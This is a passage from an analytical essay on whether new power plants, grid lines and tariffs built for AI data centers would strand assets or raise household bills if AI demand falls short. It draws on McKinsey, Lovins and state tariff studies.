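Some on-site power would let data centers open sooner than they otherwise could, rather than free up grid capacity for other users. A campus that runs on its own plant for two years and then connects to the grid still adds to grid demand in 2030, unless it keeps running the plant at peak times. McKinsey's finding about permanent plants therefore matters more than the 65 percent figure.

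Generating power on site lets a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection, but the developer still has to wait for equipment. In 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines had orders stretching years ahead, and data centers compete with utilities for these machines. Developers can use smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells, which are easier to get but often cost more to buy or run per unit of power.

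An isolated data center also needs more spare equipment than one on the grid. A 300-megawatt campus using 50-megawatt turbines would need only six if none ever stopped, but the owner might buy eight so that one could fail while another was under repair. That is a reserve of 33 percent, compared with the 20 percent PJM wants for its whole region, where thousands of customers share the spare plants.

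Gas supply is another limit. McKinsey warns that competition for pipelines could delay gas plants both on and off the grid. A data center without a grid connection may need two separate pipelines for a reliable fuel supply, and obtaining land for a new one can take longer than building the data center. Developers therefore have a reason to build closer to gas fields, if their customers don't need computing near a large city.

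Solar panels and batteries are quicker to install but can't easily run a data center alone. If solar panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a campus that draws 100 megawatts all day would need 400 megawatts of them, plus batteries holding about 1,400 megawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour night. Even then, a few cloudy days would leave the campus without power. McKinsey therefore expects solar and batteries to grow mainly as part of the wider grid. Batteries are much better suited to covering a few hours of peak demand, which is what most flexible data centers would need.

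New nuclear plants will come too late for 2030. The last two large reactors built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years behind schedule. Developers of small modular reactors hope to build faster by making more of the plant in factories, but they first have to license their designs and build the factories. McKinsey doesn't expect these reactors or new kinds of geothermal plant to add much capacity before the mid-2030s. Until then, it expects nuclear growth to come mostly from extending and upgrading existing plants. In PJM's July auction, nuclear capacity rose by just 0.13 GW. Still, a gas plant that opens in 2030 could face competition from new reactors for most of its working life.

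## If AI demand disappoints, what loses value and who pays?

AI chips would lose value fastest, while power plants and long-distance lines would hold theirs best. McKinsey is probably right that most new plants would find other customers. But a plant can run for decades without earning enough to repay the people who financed it, and a regulated utility can often pass its losses on to households. How much households would pay depends largely on the contracts that utilities are signing with data centers now.

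### Useful plants, bankrupt owners

McKinsey contrasts power with the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies overbuilt in the early 2000s. Fiber could only carry data, while power plants and lines can also serve factories, shops and homes. New plants can also replace coal plants, which still generate 15 percent of US electricity. McKinsey therefore thinks new power infrastructure is "unlikely to be stranded" if data center demand slows.

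Fiber is a poor example of this, because its one use did eventually arrive. It came too late for many of the builders. According to Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, internet use doubled in just 100 days a few times in 1995 and 1996, and telecom companies planned as if that pace would last. Their networks grew tenfold between 1996 and 2000, largely on borrowed money. In 2002, 97 percent of the fiber was still "dark", meaning that it carried no data, and it took about a decade to start making money. Video streaming and cloud computing later used much of it, but Global Crossing and WorldCom had both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. (Accounting fraud also contributed at WorldCom.)

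A closer precedent is the boom in gas-fired power plants, which McKinsey doesn't mention. Power companies expected demand to surge, partly because of the internet, and added about 242 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2004, by Lovins's figures. That is twice the 120 GW McKinsey expects new data centers to need by 2030. Electricity demand took a decade or two to catch up with the new gas plants.

Those gas plants could serve all the other customers McKinsey has in mind, and most kept running. But NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. Calpine's plants eventually proved valuable, and Constellation agreed in January 2025 to buy the company for about $27 billion, including debt. By then, the bankruptcy had long since wiped out nearly all of the original shareholders' investment.

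A useful plant can still ruin its owner. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion gas plant and expects it to earn $102 million a year for 20 years, a return of 8 percent. It borrows $700 million of that at 7 percent, so it owes lenders $66 million a year. If demand arrives ten years late and the plant earns half as much until then, the company can't pay its lenders out of the $51 million it takes in each year, even though the plant runs and customers use its power. If the lenders then take the plant and sell it cheaply, the buyer may earn a high return.

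The gas plants support McKinsey's claim that power plants stay useful, but not the claim that their owners are safe, because many of the plants became stranded assets while they were still generating electricity.

### Which assets could find another use?

The table ranks today's assets from easiest to hardest to reuse. The lifetimes are approximate.

| Asset | Typical life | Other uses | Who loses first |
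|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-connected power plant | 30–40 years or more | Any customer the grid can reach | Owner, or a utility's customers |
| Long-distance line | 40–60 years | Links regions and brings in cheaper power | Customers across the region |
| Line and substation for one site | 30–50 years | Few, unless another large user moves in | Data center or the utility's customers |
| On-site gas plant | 20–30 years | Owner can connect it to the grid or sell the equipment | Developer and its lenders |
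| Data center building | about 20 years | Other computing, if power and cooling suit it | Building's owner and its lenders |
| AI chips | 4–6 years | Cheaper computing work | Chip owner and its lenders |

Power plants and long-distance lines would keep the most value, and they rank close together. Grid congestion can stop a plant from selling its power elsewhere, while a new line can relieve that congestion even if the data center it was built to serve never opens. A substation built for a data center that never opens has no other use where it stands, although a utility short of transformers could move some of the equipment.

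On-site plants are harder to reuse. If a plant has no grid connection, its owner would have to apply for one, and Lovins reports that the average wait was five years at the end of 2023. Small engines and turbines are easy to move, but if AI demand fell everywhere, many developers would be selling them at once.

An empty data center's grid connection is still valuable. Another computing company might pay for it even if it had to replace the cooling system. A factory could use the power too, but it would have little use for most of the building.

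Chips are easy to move and can run many kinds of software, but they rank last because newer chips soon make them obsolete, leaving little time to wait for demand. Lovins cites the extreme case of the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer that could later be replaced for less than the cost of powering it for a year. Today's chips seem to be aging more slowly, since older Nvidia models still rent at high prices, but those prices were set during a shortage.

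Most of the spending is on items at the bottom of the table. Power generation and transmission make up only 5 to 8 percent of the cost of AI capacity in McKinsey's 2025 model. The International Energy Agency, cited by Lovins, estimates that powering the world's new data centers will take $0.5 trillion over five years, about 11 percent of the investment in the data centers themselves. So finding other customers for every power plant would protect only a small part of what companies are spending on AI.

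### Old coal plants can't absorb the surplus twice

McKinsey gives coal retirements as one reason that unwanted power plants would still be used. But its 2030 balance of power supply and demand already subtracts 50 to 75 GW for retiring coal and other aging plants. Those retirements contribute to the shortage it predicts, so they can't be counted again to absorb a surplus.

The table uses McKinsey's figures to estimate how much spare capacity the country would have if data centers needed less power than expected. The last column assumes companies follow McKinsey's advice and build enough extra plants to close the gap.

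| New data center demand by 2030 | Only committed plants open | Companies also fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 120 GW (McKinsey) | 30–55 GW short | none spare |
| 80 GW | 15 GW short to 10 GW spare | 40 GW spare |
| 60 GW | 5–30 GW spare | 60 GW spare |
| 30 GW | 35–60 GW spare | 90 GW spare |
| 0 GW | 65–90 GW spare | 120 GW spare |

The country has about 40 GW of spare capacity today. If only the committed plants open, data center demand would have to be 58 to 79 percent below the forecast for spare capacity to rise above that level. This is good evidence for McKinsey's view, and it doesn't depend on counting coal twice. If companies also build plants to fill the gap, a one-third shortfall in demand would be enough to raise spare capacity above today's level, so the risk of overbuilding depends on how many more plants they build.

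Growth in demand from other customers would shrink any surplus of generating capacity. If data centers account for 75 percent of all demand growth by 2030, the reduction would be 40 GW. Utilities could also close the old plants they are keeping open for AI. However, surplus capacity in Louisiana couldn't be used to meet demand in Virginia.

### Lovins's electricity bubble

Lovins thinks forecasts of AI's power needs are leading companies to build far too much. The argument starts with the three uncertain quantities a forecast has to multiply: how many AI services people will buy, how much computing each one takes, and how much electricity that computing uses. If each could be off by a factor of two, the forecast could be off by a factor of eight. Gains in computing efficiency have also long surprised forecasters. From 2010 to 2018, data centers worldwide did 550 percent more computing with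 only 6 percent more electricity.

Utilities also have a record of overestimating demand. Lovins cites a review by RMI, a clean-energy research group, which found that from 2006 to 2023 utility planners' forecasts were too high by an average of 8 percent five years ahead and 17 percent ten years ahead. Investor-owned utilities earn a return on what they build, so they benefit from high forecasts.

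The timing makes such mistakes expensive. A data center takes about 1.5 to 2.5 years to build and a gas plant takes four to six years or more, so a utility must commit its money before it knows whether the data center will be built. The plant then needs 20 to 30 years to pay for itself. Whether the expected demand appears can also depend on a few customers. Five companies accounted for 80 percent of the data center growth that Dominion, northern Virginia's main utility, expected.

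Lovins has long campaigned for energy efficiency and renewable power, and prefers solar farms and batteries to gas plants. That doesn't weaken the evidence on past forecasts, but it may help explain why Lovins is so confident in some other claims, such as that new gas and nuclear plants are "all unneeded".

The best reply is that much of the demand has since arrived. Lovins wrote in May 2025 that data centers' growth was barely visible in national electricity figures. Utility Dive reported that retail sales at AEP's utilities rose 7.5 percent that year, and that data centers were the main reason for growth among business customers. Lovins thought data centers could plausibly provide about a quarter of US demand growth this decade. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports that researchers now expect them to provide more than 40 percent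 over the next five years. Utilities' 2022 forecasts also turned out to be too low.

Lovins is still right that the boom is concentrated in a few places. AEP serves several of them, while national electricity use is growing by only about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as in 2024. New forecasts can't settle whether forecasts are inflated, because they may be inflated too.

The "12-figure overbuild" Lovins warns of is possible, but it would take a severe slump in AI demand. *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a presentation to Montana legislators, puts the cost of new coal, gas and hydroelectric plants at $1 to $3 million per megawatt. At $2 million, $100 billion buys 50 GW. If companies filled McKinsey's gap, the country would have 50 GW more spare capacity than today only if data centers needed just 30 GW by 2030, a quarter of the forecast. Wasted spending on power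 lines would make the $100 billion total easier to reach. A loss of that size is much more likely among data centers and chips, which cost $42 billion per GW, so 2 or 3 GW of unneeded capacity would be enough.

### Who pays for a plant that nobody needs?

Who pays depends on who owns the plant. Many builders in the gas boom were merchant generators, companies that sell power at market prices and have no guaranteed customers. Their shareholders and lenders took most of the losses.

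Cappers explains that regulators, by contrast, set a utility's rates to let it collect its running costs, depreciation, taxes and an allowed return on its investment from customers. The utility can include a plant in those costs if its decision to build was prudent and the plant is "used and useful". If an expected data center doesn't appear, regulators have to choose whether to charge the data center company, charge other customers or make the utility's shareholders absorb the loss. A plant that was sensible when the utility approved it may pass the prudence test, so other customers could have to pay for it.

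Suppose a utility with one million other customers builds a $1 billion, 500-megawatt gas plant and $200 million of lines for a data center that never opens. The utility needs about $120 million a year to recover that money over 30 years with an 8 percent return and pay for upkeep.

The utility can sell the plant's capacity to others. At the latest PJM auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, that would bring in about $59 million a year. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, before the data center boom pushed prices up, it would bring in about $5 million.

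The utility may also have a contract that makes the data center pay. The example uses the average demand charge in a new Dominion tariff, $244 a year per kilowatt (Feng, Liu and colleagues, *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper*, 2026). It applies that charge to 80 percent of the contracted capacity. Staff at Pennsylvania's utility regulator proposed that minimum in a model tariff, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026).

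| Contract | Data center pays | Other customers pay if power is scarce | Other customers pay in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment | $0 | $61 million | $115 million |
| 80 percent minimum | $98 million | nothing ($37 million surplus) | $17 million |

If the loss were spread over one million customers, a slump would cost each of them $115 a year without a minimum payment and $17 with one. This example leaves out profits from selling electricity and assumes that regulators charge the whole loss to customers.

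The difference between the last two columns shows a weakness in McKinsey's argument. A utility can easily resell unwanted power when other buyers are short of it, but if AI demand disappoints nationally, many utilities will be selling at the same time.

Something like the example has already happened. EUCI, which runs training courses for the power industry, reports that AEP utilities in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky acquired 750 megawatts of capacity for data centers that never materialized, and have been trying to sell it into PJM's market. The capacity would earn up to $89 million a year at the latest auction price, but only $8 million at the 2024/25 price.

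Minimum payments can also end before a plant is paid off, or stop if the customer goes bankrupt. Dominion's tariff has a 14-year minimum contract, and more than half the cost of a 30-year plant would still be unpaid when that contract ended. Lovins warns that the developer may be a "throwaway subsidiary" created to protect a rich parent company. If the data center in the example had posted collateral equal to half of its minimum charges for 14 years, as AEP Ohio requires of customers with weaker credit, the utility would have about $680 million, enough to cover the losses in a slump for about six years.

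Lovins would go further and make developers buy a bond or insurance to cover everything they promise to pay. An independent insurer would then price the risk, and if failure is as unlikely as developers say, the cover should be cheap. This is a good idea for ordinary failures, but it would work less well in a national slump, when many developers might default together. Insurers who foresaw this might charge a lot or refuse to sell the cover.

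### What states now require

State regulators and the utilities they oversee provide most of the protection for households. By August 17, 2026, the research company Halcyon had counted 264 filings for large-load tariffs, Utility Dive reports. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle examined 55 of them. Tariffs proposed before 2025 had an average minimum contract of five years, while newer ones averaged 12. Minimum bills and collateral were already common, and exit fees are becoming more common.

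The terms still vary widely. Minimum contract lengths range from five years at Entergy Louisiana to a proposed 20 years at El Paso Electric. The size at which the rules start to apply ranges from under 1 megawatt to 150 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt data center could face strict terms in one place and avoid them in another. Some tariffs let customers reduce their contracted capacity. Ameren Missouri allows cuts of up to 20 percent without a fee, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US*.

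Older tariffs offer much less protection. Of the five tariffs that Feng and colleagues compare, only Dominion's new one has a minimum demand charge, and it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Georgia Power's long-standing tariff for large customers charges for electricity used plus a monthly fee of about $290. Under that tariff alone, a data center that used no electricity would owe little more than the fee. Georgia's regulators now allow utilities to require minimum bills and longer contracts from very large customers, according to *Data Centers Electricity Payments* (McWard, 2026). In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires the utility commission to decide what counts as a "reasonable share" of grid upgrade costs for large customers, according to the Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid*.

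These rules mostly protect customers from losses on future contracts. A utility that has already built for a customer on an old tariff may have no minimum payment to collect.

### Federal action and company pledges

The federal government has much less control over household bills. In June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers, and told them to prevent costs from shifting among users of the transmission system. It left the states to prevent cost shifts among retail customers, including households.

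FERC wants a standard agreement for PJM under which large customers bear the costs and risks of the network upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states still objected that FERC's order didn't settle who pays for network upgrades. Both accounts could be right, because it is easier to assign one data center the cost of a substation than the cost of a long-distance line that serves many customers.

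In October, the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that PJM can charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would help because a utility can't bill a customer that has dropped its project unless the utility has recorded which plant it built for that customer.

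The grid operators filed their reforms on November 16. PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. PJM's plan could reduce the mismatch between plants and data centers if FERC approves it, but it wouldn't by itself determine who pays when a data center drops out.

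Technology companies have also pledged to pay for the generation and transmission built for them, even if they don't use the power. Harvard's Salata Institute calls this perhaps the most achievable part of their pledge, because states can write it into 10- to 15-year contracts. But the size of the payments is unresolved, and in the example above it determines whether customers lose $17 or $115 a year. A pledge by large companies also does little about smaller developers, which are more likely to fail.

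### Have data centers already raised household bills?

The evidence on whether other customers subsidize data centers is mixed, and the answer differs by region. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), from the consulting firm that also published the tariff comparison, finds no quantitative evidence of past subsidies and describes demand growth as one of many influences on rates.

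The clearest case of harm is in PJM, where the market monitor attributes nearly half of recent capacity charges to data centers. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, cites an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists that customers in seven PJM states also took on $4.4 billion of utilities' data center costs in 2024. Utilities usually recover construction costs over decades, so the effect on a single year's bills would be much smaller than $4.4 billion.

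*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attributes higher bills to market rules rather than data center demand. In PJM, the two causes are hard to separate because expected data center demand raised the auction price, and the rules apply that price to everyone's capacity. Different rules could have protected households from the increase, but the increase would have been much smaller without the data centers.

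Bills may rise further even if AI succeeds. Lovins cites a Virginia state study that found data centers could add $14 to $37 a month to household bills by 2040, before inflation.

New data centers can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center adds $100 million of costs and buys 2 billion kilowatt-hours, which lowers the average to 9.2 cents. If the data center then closes and owes no minimum payment, the remaining customers pay 11 cents. Past bills come mostly from years when data centers were opening and paying for power, so they are of little use for estimating what other customers would owe if many data centers left.
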